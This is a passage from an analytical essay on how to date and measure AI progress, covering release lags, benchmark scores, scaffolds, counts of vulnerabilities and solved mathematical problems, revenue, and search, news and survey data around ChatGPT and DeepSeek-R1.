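Obsolete replied that the critics compared GPT-5 with rival models that were only months old, but remembered GPT-4 as an advance on much older technology. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025) lists six models that OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, only 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. If OpenAI had released nothing between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5, the public would have seen a single jump of 13.4 points.

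The newsletter review *GPT-5* fell between the two. It rated the model about equal to its rivals on difficult science questions and judged its gain in advanced mathematics in line with the trend.

Saturation made the second step look smaller on older tests. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-5 scored 93.4%. The 26-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 still raised the odds of solving a problem sevenfold, from about 2:1 to about 14:1.

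The time horizon measure has a higher ceiling. The next table uses Epoch AI's growth figures, and its last row uses the date GPT-4 finished training instead of its release date.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Months between releases | 34 | 29 |
| Growth in time horizon | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Number of doublings | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Months per doubling | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Months per doubling, with GPT-4 dated to August 2022 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

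By release date, progress was slightly faster after GPT-4. If GPT-4 is instead dated to the end of its training, progress slowed by a third. The last row corrects only one of the three models, so it is not necessarily more accurate. If GPT-3 and GPT-5 also had lags of seven months, the intervals would go back to 34 and 29 months. But if GPT-3 had a lag of seven months and GPT-5 only two, the doubling time would have lengthened from 6.6 months to 7.3. The comparison rules out anything like a halt, but it doesn't show whether progress sped up or slowed down a little.

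The sceptics were largely right about pretraining, at least at OpenAI, where pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But they were wrong to conclude that AI might not get much better, since the record ECI score rose by more than 20 points in the 15 months after GPT-5. Correcting the dates of test scores cannot settle Marcus's point about usefulness, because it doesn't show how much those scores are worth to a business.

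### When one company catches up

A company that has fallen behind can make an enormous leap without moving the frontier at all. In early September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Google had released four of its cheaper Flash models in 106 days, while the flagship it had promised for June was still missing. Its best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Argon arrived at the end of the month with a score of 53, and the size of the jump depends on the comparison, as the figures in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) show:

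| Compared with | Score | Argon's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's last model above the Flash class | 30 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's best model at the time | 41 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI | 53 | 0 |

Google narrowed its gap with the leading models considerably, but Argon did not advance the frontier. It tied with GPT-6 Astra only on the earlier version of the index. On the harder version that Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October, GPT-6 Astra scored 57 and Argon 50, according to the figures in 凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026).

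Carbon took first place on the index with 59, nine points above Argon but only one above the previous leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Google at first gave the model only to selected cybersecurity defenders (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). By the time it opened Carbon to paying customers on 10 November, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, which ranks higher on the same index. Because of the 13-day restricted stage, Carbon never led the publicly available models.

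Neon followed eight days later and scored one point more than Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Over those weeks Google went from one big, late improvement to several small ones, and a reader of headlines could easily have mistaken this for a breakthrough followed by a slowdown.

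Some of this was predictable. FutureSearch noted in August that Google was about 15 points behind the leaders, but that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had both taken first place on release. That pattern was a reason to expect a large step from Gemini 4.

The same arithmetic applies to countries. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. If a Chinese company narrowed the gap from 14 months to four with one release, it would gain ten months on the leaders, or almost 12 points at a rate of 14 points a year. That might be very important for competition between the two countries, but it shouldn't change a forecast of the world's best score.

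### Smoothing out release frequency

Epoch AI's "daily interpolated" data connect record scores with straight lines, which can correct for uneven release schedules. Suppose a company improves by 14 points a year and releases one model a year until month 24, then one every month. The table compares the interpolated scores with a frontier held flat between releases.

| Month | 12 | 18 | 23 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
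|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held flat until the next release | 114 | 114 | 114 | 128 | 135 | 142 |
| Daily interpolated | 114 | 121 | 126.8 | 128 | 135 | 142 |

From month 23 to month 36, the flat version rises by 28 points, or about 26 a year. The interpolated version rises by 15.2 points, or about 14 a year, which is the true rate.

Records-only data would give the right slope in this example, since every release lies on the same line. But 13 of the 15 releases come from months 24 to 36, so that year almost entirely determines how well a curve seems to fit. Frequent releases also worsen the bias from lucky records. If a company releases four equally capable models and each score has a typical error of 1.2 points, the highest score will be about 1.2 points too high on average.

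Interpolation spreads a real step evenly over the months before it, so a sudden gain at the end of a quiet year looks gradual. It also gives no estimate for the period since the latest record, and it does not correct for release lag. It makes sense to use records to measure the size of a step and interpolated data to measure the rate of progress. Epoch AI found the acceleration of 2024 in both kinds of data, which makes it unlikely that a busier release schedule caused it.

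### What stays hidden

Outsiders can estimate how far ahead a company's internal models might be, even though they cannot date a model they have never heard of. At 14 points a year on the ECI, a release lag of 13 days amounts to half a point and a lag of seven months to about 8 points. The public record is 174, so the best internal model would score between 174.5 and 182. The low end is almost certainly too low, because the 13 days cover only Carbon's restricted stage and not the time when only Google had the model.

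The hidden lead grows when progress speeds up. Suppose a company's internal rate of progress doubles today to 28 points a year and its lag stays at seven months. The public trend will not change for seven months, during which the company's lead over its own public models will grow from 8 points to 16. The lag may also lengthen. Obsolete argues that a company whose AI could automate AI research would have a powerful incentive to keep this secret and use the system for its own work. Public releases would then be least informative when forecasters needed them most, unless the law required companies to report what they use internally.

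A model that a company shares with only a few partners can still have publicly visible effects. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's partners had been using that model to find and fix flaws before its public release. The rise in disclosures is useful evidence that a strong model exists, but it came two months after Anthropic announced the model, and forecasters could not have turned it into a score for the chart.

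## Separating the model from the product and the spending

Correct dates show when a model reached the public, but not how much of an improvement came from the model. On the same day, a company may also improve the interface, add tools, cut the price or spend more on running the model. To isolate the model's contribution, a forecaster needs to compare cases that differ only in the model.

### Changing one thing at a time

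The first comparison gives similar users the same model through the old product and the new one. The second keeps the product fixed and varies the model. The invented figures below show the share of a set of office tasks that users complete.

| | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 35% |
| New model | 40% | 70% |

If a company replaces its model and product at once and its users' results rise from 20% to 70%, headline writers will probably credit the new model with all 50 points. But the new model adds only 20 points in the old product and 35 in the new one. The new product adds 15 points with the old model and 30 with the new one. Each change adds more when combined with the other because the better model makes better use of the new product's tools, so the forecaster should credit the model with a range of 20 to 35 points.

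Companies rarely publish results for the two mixed cases. One of them can often be tested through an application programming interface (API), which lets developers send text to a model from their own software, without the consumer product.

### The models behind ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but ChatGPT's model line goes back to GPT-3 in 2020. In January 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, which it had trained further to follow instructions. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), it built ChatGPT on one of its GPT-3.5 models, which it had finished training early that year. Developers could use GPT-3.5 models through the API for months before ChatGPT launched.

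Few people outside the field knew about the models that came between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. AIwire (2022) noted that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5. Anyone who compared ChatGPT with the GPT-3 of 2020 therefore saw more than two years of progress at once.

OpenAI made three changes for ChatGPT:

- **Further training.** People wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. Others ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to steer the model towards the answers they preferred. It had trained InstructGPT in much the same way, but with less emphasis on dialogue.
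- **A chat window.** Users could ask follow-up questions and correct misunderstandings without writing any code.
- **Free access.** OpenAI charged nothing during what it called a "research preview".

ChatGPT's chat window and free access are part of the product, but the further training changed the model itself, so ChatGPT is not a clean example of a new product built around an old model.

The people who built ChatGPT did not consider its underlying ability new. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in *MIT Technology Review*. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, said it was "not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". John Schulman, a co-founder, said the models' raw abilities "don't actually differ substantially" on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". Liam Fedus, a scientist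 on the project, said the conversational data had "a big positive impact".

Companies usually exaggerate how new their products are, which makes these statements more credible. But OpenAI had prepared for the launch assuming that ChatGPT posed no completely new risk, so its staff had some reason to play down the change. The interview includes no scores that would let an outsider check what "substantially" means.

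Adoption rose far more than benchmark scores did. Thompson (2022) reports in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that GPT-3 had a million users within two years, while ChatGPT had a million in five days and 100 million in two months. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), OpenAI's employees had bet on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. They knew the model well but underestimated its popularity at least tenfold, so knowing what a model can do is evidently a poor guide to how many people will use it.

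Leike said that OpenAI didn't understand what had made ChatGPT spread so fast. Usage, search and news data cannot show the cause, because the new model, the chat window and free access all arrived together. A free chat window running InstructGPT would have been an informative comparison, but OpenAI never launched one.

It is easier to find a case where the model changed but the product stayed the same. In March 2023 OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying users in the same chat window as GPT-3.5. Anyone who asked both models the same question could attribute most of the difference between the answers to the model.

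### When usability counts as capability

One could reasonably object that making an ability usable is itself a gain in capability, because an ability nobody can use has no effect on the world. Leike partly agreed, calling the work on making ChatGPT helpful and easy to use "amazing progress". Schulman added that ChatGPT "more readily infers intent", which sounds like an ability of the model rather than a feature of its interface.

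Whether a gain is real depends partly on who is using the model. Suppose an expert at writing instructions gets good answers to 60% of questions from both the old and new versions, while a beginner gets 25% from the old version and 50% from the new one. A benchmark with carefully written instructions would show no improvement, but the beginner would be right to say that the new version gives twice as many good answers.

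A forecast of when AI will first be able to do something for its most skilled users should ignore how the model is packaged as a product. Such a forecast might estimate when a model can carry out a research project, or when a skilled attacker can use one to find a new kind of software flaw. Skilled developers had GPT-3.5 for months before the public heard of it, so a forecaster who treated ChatGPT's launch as a jump in frontier capability would have predicted dates that were too early.

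Forecasts of how many people will use AI for something, such as writing school essays, replacing paid work or attempting fraud, should account for how the model is packaged as a product. A forecaster who expected mass essay-writing to start when the GPT-3.5 models reached the API would have been most of a year too early. Packaging also matters when forecasting misuse by beginners, because they benefit most from a system that can work out what they want.

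A better interface can bring out only what the model can already do, so it usually produces a one-time gain, and later progress depends on better models. It can change the rate of progress indirectly if the product brings in money or data for the next model. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that data from ChatGPT's use "feeds into a future model".

### How much the surrounding tools add

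Tools are harder to classify than a chat window, because they can let a model complete tasks it couldn't otherwise attempt. A model that writes code needs software, called a scaffold, that runs its commands and returns the results. If companies' own scaffolds were much better than the ones testers use, published time horizons would be too short, and a new scaffold could look like a new model.

In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Nikola Jurkovic tested this by holding two models fixed and changing the scaffold. Anthropic designed Claude Code for its Claude models, and OpenAI designed Codex for its own. METR's standard scaffolds are more general:

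- **ReAct** is a simple loop. The model takes an action, sees the result and takes another.
- **Triframe** adds a review before each action. One copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Only the highest-rated action goes ahead.

Jurkovic ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared their time horizons with METR's earlier results for Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To estimate the uncertainty, Jurkovic used a bootstrap, which redraws the results at random many times and recalculates the time horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

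Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving in Claude Code when it reached its limit of 8 million tokens, so Jurkovic raised the limit to 32 million. The preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR had also tried three other models in Claude Code or Codex and found no major improvement.

In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a critique of METR's benchmark, the critic called this result "really surprising". One likely reason for it is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. METR's tasks have no user, but GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end even after the plan had turned out badly.

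The comparison is good evidence that better coding products did not cause most of the long rise in METR's series, which spans far more than one or two doublings. It is weaker evidence about a single jump, because an effect that is small compared with the whole trend could still look like a jump. Jurkovic thought that a version of GPT-5 trained specially for Codex might do better in Codex, though probably not by more than a factor of two. At the November 2026 pace, a factor of two is 3.6 months of progress, more than the 3.2 months by which Claude Opus 4.6 was ahead of schedule.

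Jurkovic also compared good scaffolds with other good scaffolds. Taking away all of a model's tools or adding a human user could have a much larger effect. A forecaster can use METR's result to compare models on well-defined tasks that the models carry out alone, but it is not evidence that products make no difference to working programmers.

### What a count of discoveries measures

Extra spending can inflate counts of real achievements, such as software flaws found or theorems proved, just as extra attempts can inflate a test score:

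discoveries = (spending ÷ cost per attempt) × chance of success per attempt

A company that spends four times as much on the same model should find about four times as many flaws, until it runs out of easy ones. A better model raises the chance of success or lowers the cost, but a higher count alone cannot show whether either of these changed or the company just spent more.

In METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for a change of slope around January 2026 in counts of publicly recorded discoveries. They used AI agents to gather and analyse the data, and warn that errors probably remain despite their checks.

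Reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit, rose sharply. The table's last column shows METR's counts for part of 2026 as a yearly rate.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
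| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 flaws at OpenSSL. At Microsoft, only 1.3% of the reports credit AI. People may not always mention that they used it, or they may have searched harder. Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing flaws through Project Glasswing.

The security company VulnCheck found that the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by 10%. Part of the gap may close later, because attackers often take months or years to exploit a flaw.

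The more serious flaws show a similar surge in discovery. *Solutions to the vulnpocalypse are here. They’re just not evenly distributed* (Saxe, 2026) tracks vulnerabilities that let a stranger break into a business system over the internet without logging in or getting the victim to click anything. Their number rose from about 126 a quarter in 2025 to 617 in the third quarter of 2026. Saxe argues that such charts mostly show defenders finding more bugs. That could make software safer if defenders fix the bugs quickly. A forecaster of cyberattacks should therefore rely more on counts of exploited flaws, and treat counts of reported flaws as evidence of how well and how hard people are searching.

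METR found a likely but less clear acceleration in mathematics and no clear acceleration in algorithm optimisation. For algorithms, it tracked seven series, including training speeds for small AI models and the strength of the chess engine Stockfish. Stockfish has gained around 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a recent speed-up. AI had contributed some records in the training series, but neither of those series showed an acceleration like the one in vulnerabilities.

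One of the seven series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, changed sharply within two months. It describes how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. Six improvements since 2010 had lowered the best proved upper limit by only 0.0024, to about 2.371. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an October result by an OpenAI model that lowers it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as the six earlier ones combined. The limit is theoretical, so the result doesn't mean that computers now multiply such tables faster.

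METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields:

1. **Spending.** People may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities, with AI or without it.
2. **Difficulty for AI.** Models may be better suited to some fields, because of their training or because of the nature of the problems.
3. **Disclosure.** Companies may keep their discoveries secret in some fields, especially in AI research itself.
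4. **Data quality.** Poor records can hide an acceleration.

Secrecy probably explains part of the flat record in optimisation. OpenAI, for example, credits its own model with work that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. But secrecy is a poor explanation for Stockfish's flat record, because its developers work in public and an outside tester plays every version 20,000 times against a fixed opponent. With that much testing, poor data can't explain it either. The remaining explanations are that little is spent on the work or that it is hard for AI, and METR lacks the cost-per-attempt figures needed to tell these apart.

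### Counting solved mathematical problems

Mathematics has better records of cost, which make the case for a real jump much stronger. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had tried about 4,000, a success rate of 9%. The papers fully solve 63% of the 372, so the rate for full solutions is about 6%. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, which shows how much the rate depends on which problems a company selects.

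Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost the same, the whole effort cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. A quoted cost per result that leaves out failed attempts can therefore be too low by a factor of ten.

Even basic facts about cost can be unclear. In August OpenAI had published ten earlier results and said the tokens used to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Its wording, quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, appears to mean the total, but Willison (2026) read it as the cost of each solution. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve.

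*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the best measure of the overall pace. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them, and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The resolved problems include the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the company's internal models.

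An older estimate gives a similar picture of the normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* puts the half-life of a notable conjecture at about 100 years, meaning that half remain open after a century. The chance of resolving any one of them in six months would then be:

1 − 2^(−0.5/100) = 0.35%

Out of 100 such problems, mathematicians would normally resolve about 0.35 in six months. The actual number was 32, roughly 90 times as many. AI Impacts took its conjectures from Wikipedia and warns of several biases, but none is likely to account for a difference that large.

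Extra spending can't explain the jump in results. Even at $11,000 per result, many universities could have paid for hundreds in 2024 if the models of the time had been able to produce them. So the models must have improved a great deal. Spending and release dates do help explain why so many results came at once, since OpenAI ran thousands of attempts and published the successes together.

The count is a worse guide to how fast AI is improving now:

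- **Mentions are not importance.** A problem in a large field gets more mentions than an equally deep one in a small field, and the count gives every problem the same weight.
- **Companies choose famous problems.** The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) accuses them of treating mathematics as an advertising opportunity. It objects to a contest at Caltech for which Anthropic and OpenAI supplied $2 million in credits. A list of famous problems will therefore show more progress than mathematics as a whole.
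- **The list runs out.** At 32 every six months, the remaining 68 problems would last about 13 months. The pace has to fall after that even if the models keep improving, and it may fall sooner if the hardest problems are left.

Adding new problems doesn't fully solve this. Tao (2026), a mathematician, argues that anyone can invent endless new questions, but very few are worth answering, and AI is using up the good ones. A forecaster could instead draw up a fixed list of problems, give each new model the same budget, and record how many it solves that earlier models couldn't.

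The date of a solution needs checking too. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, but the site had only just recorded the solutions. METR also found an unexplained rise in Erdős solutions in 2024, so AI may not be responsible for every change in the trend.

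Researchers also disagree about what kind of ability these results demonstrate. In August, Schneier (2026) divided most of them into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*. But counterexamples make up only 21% of OpenAI's October results, and djbinder finds that their share among AI results on the top 300 problems is slightly lower than among human results of the past decade. The point about known techniques is harder to test, because human mathematicians also combine existing methods.

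Solved problems are weak evidence of immediate usefulness. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, though he expected the ideas to lead to some eventually. Forecasters need a different measure of what AI is currently worth to its users.

### Revenue as a measure of usefulness

Revenue is an attractive measure because customers have to spend money. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls it his favourite "benchmark" and the hardest to game. A developer can train a model to do well on a test, but it is much harder to get thousands of businesses to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. Todd also argues that competition from free models holds prices down, so revenue is more likely to understate the value of AI than to exaggerate it.

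In Todd's figures from spring 2026, which leave out Google, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. This apparent acceleration reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose towards Anthropic's as its share increased.

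| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, tripling every year | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Company B, growing tenfold every year | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total | 11 | 40 | 190 | 1,270 |
| Growth of the total | – | 3.6-fold | 4.8-fold | 6.7-fold |

Neither company's growth speeds up, but the growth rate of their combined revenue nearly doubles. Some of company B's growth may also come from customers leaving company A, a source that shrinks as B takes over the market. To tell the difference, Todd watches whether Anthropic keeps its faster growth rate once it earns most of the revenue, or slows to OpenAI's pace.

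Revenue growth over short periods is an especially unreliable measure of capability. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. Todd thought this could not last, because there weren't enough chips to serve that many customers. When chips are scarce, revenue depends on how many chips a company can get as well as how useful its model is. Rental prices for chips had also risen by 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. If companies pass these costs on to customers, their revenue can rise without any increase in use.

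Revenue also reflects the interface, the price and the sales staff, not just the model. ChatGPT's launch would not have shown up in revenue, because the product was free. Later, a subscription could have raised revenue with no change in the model. Revenue is most useful for forecasts of AI's economic effects or of how much companies can spend on chips. For a forecast of what models can do, it is supporting evidence at best, and only after the forecaster has separated the companies and checked for changes in price and supply.

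## Reading search, news and survey data

Search and news data cover more of the public than revenue data, which leave out everyone who has heard of a model without paying for it. They also change within days of a release, often before testers have scored the new model, so they shape most people's first impression of it.

### What Google Trends measures

Google Trends tracks how often people search for something. Google takes a sample of its searches, works out a term's share of them in each period, and scales the results so that the highest is 100. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) gives the calculation as:

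index = 100 × (k ÷ n) ÷ (K ÷ N)

Here k is the number of searches for the term among n sampled searches in one period. K and N are the corresponding numbers for the period in which the term was most popular.

A month's score can therefore change after the month ends. In this invented example, someone looks up the same term after month 3 and again after month 4.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
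| Searches for the term, per million | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 |
| Index after month 3 | 25 | 50 | 100 | – |
| Index after month 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 100 |

Month 3's score drops from 100 to 8, although the number of searches that month hasn't changed. Another term that rose from 200 to 800 searches per million over the first three months would also have scored 25, 50 and 100, despite being a hundred times as popular. Later growth also makes the rise in searches after ChatGPT's launch look small on a chart that includes 2025. According to Ahrefs' *ChatGPT Gets Googled More Than YouTube, Instagram, Facebook, and TikTok* (2026), searches for ChatGPT overtook those for YouTube in April 2025.

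Journalists often treat the Google Trends index as an absolute level. Electronic Specifier's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT with 50x Google trends* reported that DeepSeek's score had risen fiftyfold in a week, "hitting 100", but every term with enough searches hits 100 at its own peak. The fiftyfold figure is imprecise because Google rounds scores to whole numbers. A starting score of 2 could mean anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so the actual rise was between 40-fold and 67-fold.

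Comparisons between countries can mislead too. AlbaniaTech's *DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT with 50x Google Trends surge in a week* gives China a score of 100 and Hong Kong 22. But China blocks Google, so the Chinese score reflects a large share of a small and unusual set of searches.

Google adds random noise to its search data to protect privacy, which can create false spikes for rarely searched terms. It also changed how it collects the data in 2011, 2016 and 2022. The January 2022 change reportedly raised measured search volumes, so a chart covering 2021 to 2023 may exaggerate the growth of interest in AI.

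The simplest way to make a search score of "100" more informative is to include a familiar term in the same query. Stewart (2023) found in *How popular is ChatGPT?* that in ChatGPT's first three months, Americans searched for it more than for Taylor Swift, but only about a third as often as for the word game Wordle. Searches for Wordle had by then fallen to about a third of their spring 2022 level, so searches for ChatGPT were at roughly a ninth of that level.

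Because Google Trends rounds its values, comparing a rare term with a very popular one can reduce the rare term to a row of zeros. In *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, West (2020) solves this with a chain of reference terms, each close enough in popularity to the next for a reliable comparison. Google (2025) has begun testing an API that keeps the same scale across requests, but it covers only about five years and doesn't give the number of searches. Google also recommends searching by "topic" instead of by exact term, since a topic includes misspellings and other languages.

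### What news counts measure

The GDELT Project monitors online news around the world and machine-translates articles from 65 languages. Its standard timeline, described in GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*, divides the number of articles that mention a term by the number of all articles it monitored in that period. Without this division, the count could rise just because GDELT had added more newspapers. Haptonstahl, Scherer and colleagues (2023) point out in *GDELTtools* that the number of sources has grown over the years, and unevenly between countries. Anyone comparing a news peak with a release date should turn off GDELT's optional smoothing, which can move peaks several days or weeks later.

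The choice of outlets can affect the result more than the event does. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) counted articles about AI before and after ChatGPT's launch and found that the monthly average rose more than sixfold, from 132 to 842. Coverage at BuzzFeed only about tripled. At Fox News, just 1% of the articles in the collection came from the six months before the launch, so coverage there rose about a hundredfold if the later period was also six months long. A forecaster should choose the outlets before a release and keep the same list afterwards.

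News volume also depends on what interests journalists. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested to Columbia Journalism Review that ChatGPT got so much coverage partly because it had direct implications for journalism. An equally large advance in chip design would probably get less coverage.

### What surveys measure

Organisations such as the Pew Research Center and the Reuters Institute survey people about whether they have heard of AI products or used them. Unlike search data, these surveys include people who never looked anything up. In April 2023, after ChatGPT had been in the news worldwide for months, about half of American voters said in a Fox News poll that they were not very or not at all familiar with programs like it. Evidently, a minority of the public can produce a large surge in searches.

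Surveys are too infrequent to date a jump. If one runs every spring, ChatGPT's launch, the arrival of AI in Microsoft's search engine and the release of GPT-4 all fall between the same two waves, and the results can't separate them. Changes in question wording also make waves hard to compare. *Coupled-NeuralHP* calls Pew's panel the only nationally representative survey of attitudes to AI whose questions have stayed the same from wave to wave. The paper reports a correlation of 0.57 between searches and this survey, but it rests on only three dates, so it would need to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

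Awareness also has a ceiling. Once 95% of people have heard of AI chatbots, a new model can raise the figure by at most five points. With 1,000 people in each wave, chance alone can produce a difference of almost two points between waves. Questions about having heard "a lot", or about use in the past week, leave more room for a rise, but they eventually reach a ceiling too. Weekly use also depends on price and habit as well as on what the models can do.

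### ChatGPT's two surges

Attention to ChatGPT rose twice in its first months, although OpenAI had launched only one product, built on a model from its existing GPT-3.5 series. The GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search* finds that news coverage began on launch day, 30 November 2022, and rose sharply from 4 December. It then levelled off until 4 January 2023, when it began to climb in a nearly straight line.

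No new model explains the January rise, because GPT-4 did not come out until 14 March. Columbia Journalism Review mentions three events from around the time that coverage took off. BuzzFeed announced that it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. These came in late January and February, so they may have sustained the rise but cannot have started it. The end of the holidays and two stories from the first week of January are more likely causes. That week, New York City blocked ChatGPT on its schools' networks, and the press reported Microsoft's plans for Bing.

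Searches followed almost the same curve as news, but without the news peak on 7 December. The two curves are not independent evidence of a jump, because people search for what they read about, and editors commission articles about what people search for. Dating AI progress by these curves would suggest a second breakthrough in January 2023, when none occurred.

### DeepSeek-R1

The reaction to DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was faster and included a stock market panic. The main events took five weeks.

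| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the base model for R1 |
| 11 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases its phone app |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 25 January | DeepSeek's website gets 8.2 million visits in a day |
| 27 January | Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, loses about 17% of its share price |
| 28 January | Visits peak at 49 million |
| 31 January | Visits are down to 29.2 million |

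The app was getting about 300,000 downloads a day before it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps, ahead of ChatGPT. Parkin (2025), in *Media Insights*, counted about 70,000 media mentions worldwide, more than 63,000 of them on 26 January. That date is doubtful because it was a Sunday, and much of the coverage described a stock market panic that came on the Monday. Parkin works for a public relations company, and the article also mentions a fall in OpenAI's shares, although OpenAI was not listed on any stock exchange. The count is good evidence of a huge surge in coverage, but not of its exact size or timing.

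On 27 January, people around the world searched for DeepSeek slightly more than for ChatGPT, with index scores of 28 and 25. But even at its peak, DeepSeek's website had only half as many visits as ChatGPT's 99.3 million on 25 January, according to figures in TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. People who already use a product every day have little reason to search for it, so search interest reflects curiosity more than use and favours newcomers.

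R1's test scores were good but set no records. It scored 139.7 on the ECI, three points below OpenAI's o1, which had come out a month earlier. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at about 142.3 on the day of R1's release, so R1 was a little over two months behind it. On METR's tasks, R1 had a time horizon of 27 minutes, compared with 39 minutes for o1. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) reports that o1 beat R1 on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek had published both models' scores. Even this comparison may overstate R1's ability, because developers choose which scores to publish, and there is some evidence that openly downloadable models like R1 are tuned more aggressively to benchmarks.

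The excitement was mostly about cost. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) puts the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, a fiftieth of that of comparable models. If that comparison is right, DeepSeek was almost three years ahead of the trend, even if the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold every year.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the opposite. In Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he reasons as follows:

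1. Training costs for a given quality fall by about four times a year.
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly a year older than V3, so an equally good model should have cost up to four times less.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount that Amodei equates to a further factor of two in cost.
4. A cost eight times below Sonnet's would therefore be exactly on trend.

Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million. Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", which fits his conclusion if the actual cost was below $45 million.

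The two sides agree on what V3 cost but differ on what to compare it with. If V3 cost a fiftieth as much as a rival, that rival cost $280 million, many times more than Sonnet. The fourfold rate is also a weak point, because it is Amodei's guess. An estimate his team published in 2020 was only 1.68-fold a year, though it left out some sources of savings. At that rate, the expected saving would be about 3.4-fold, and V3 would be ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more than $19 million, which it very probably did.

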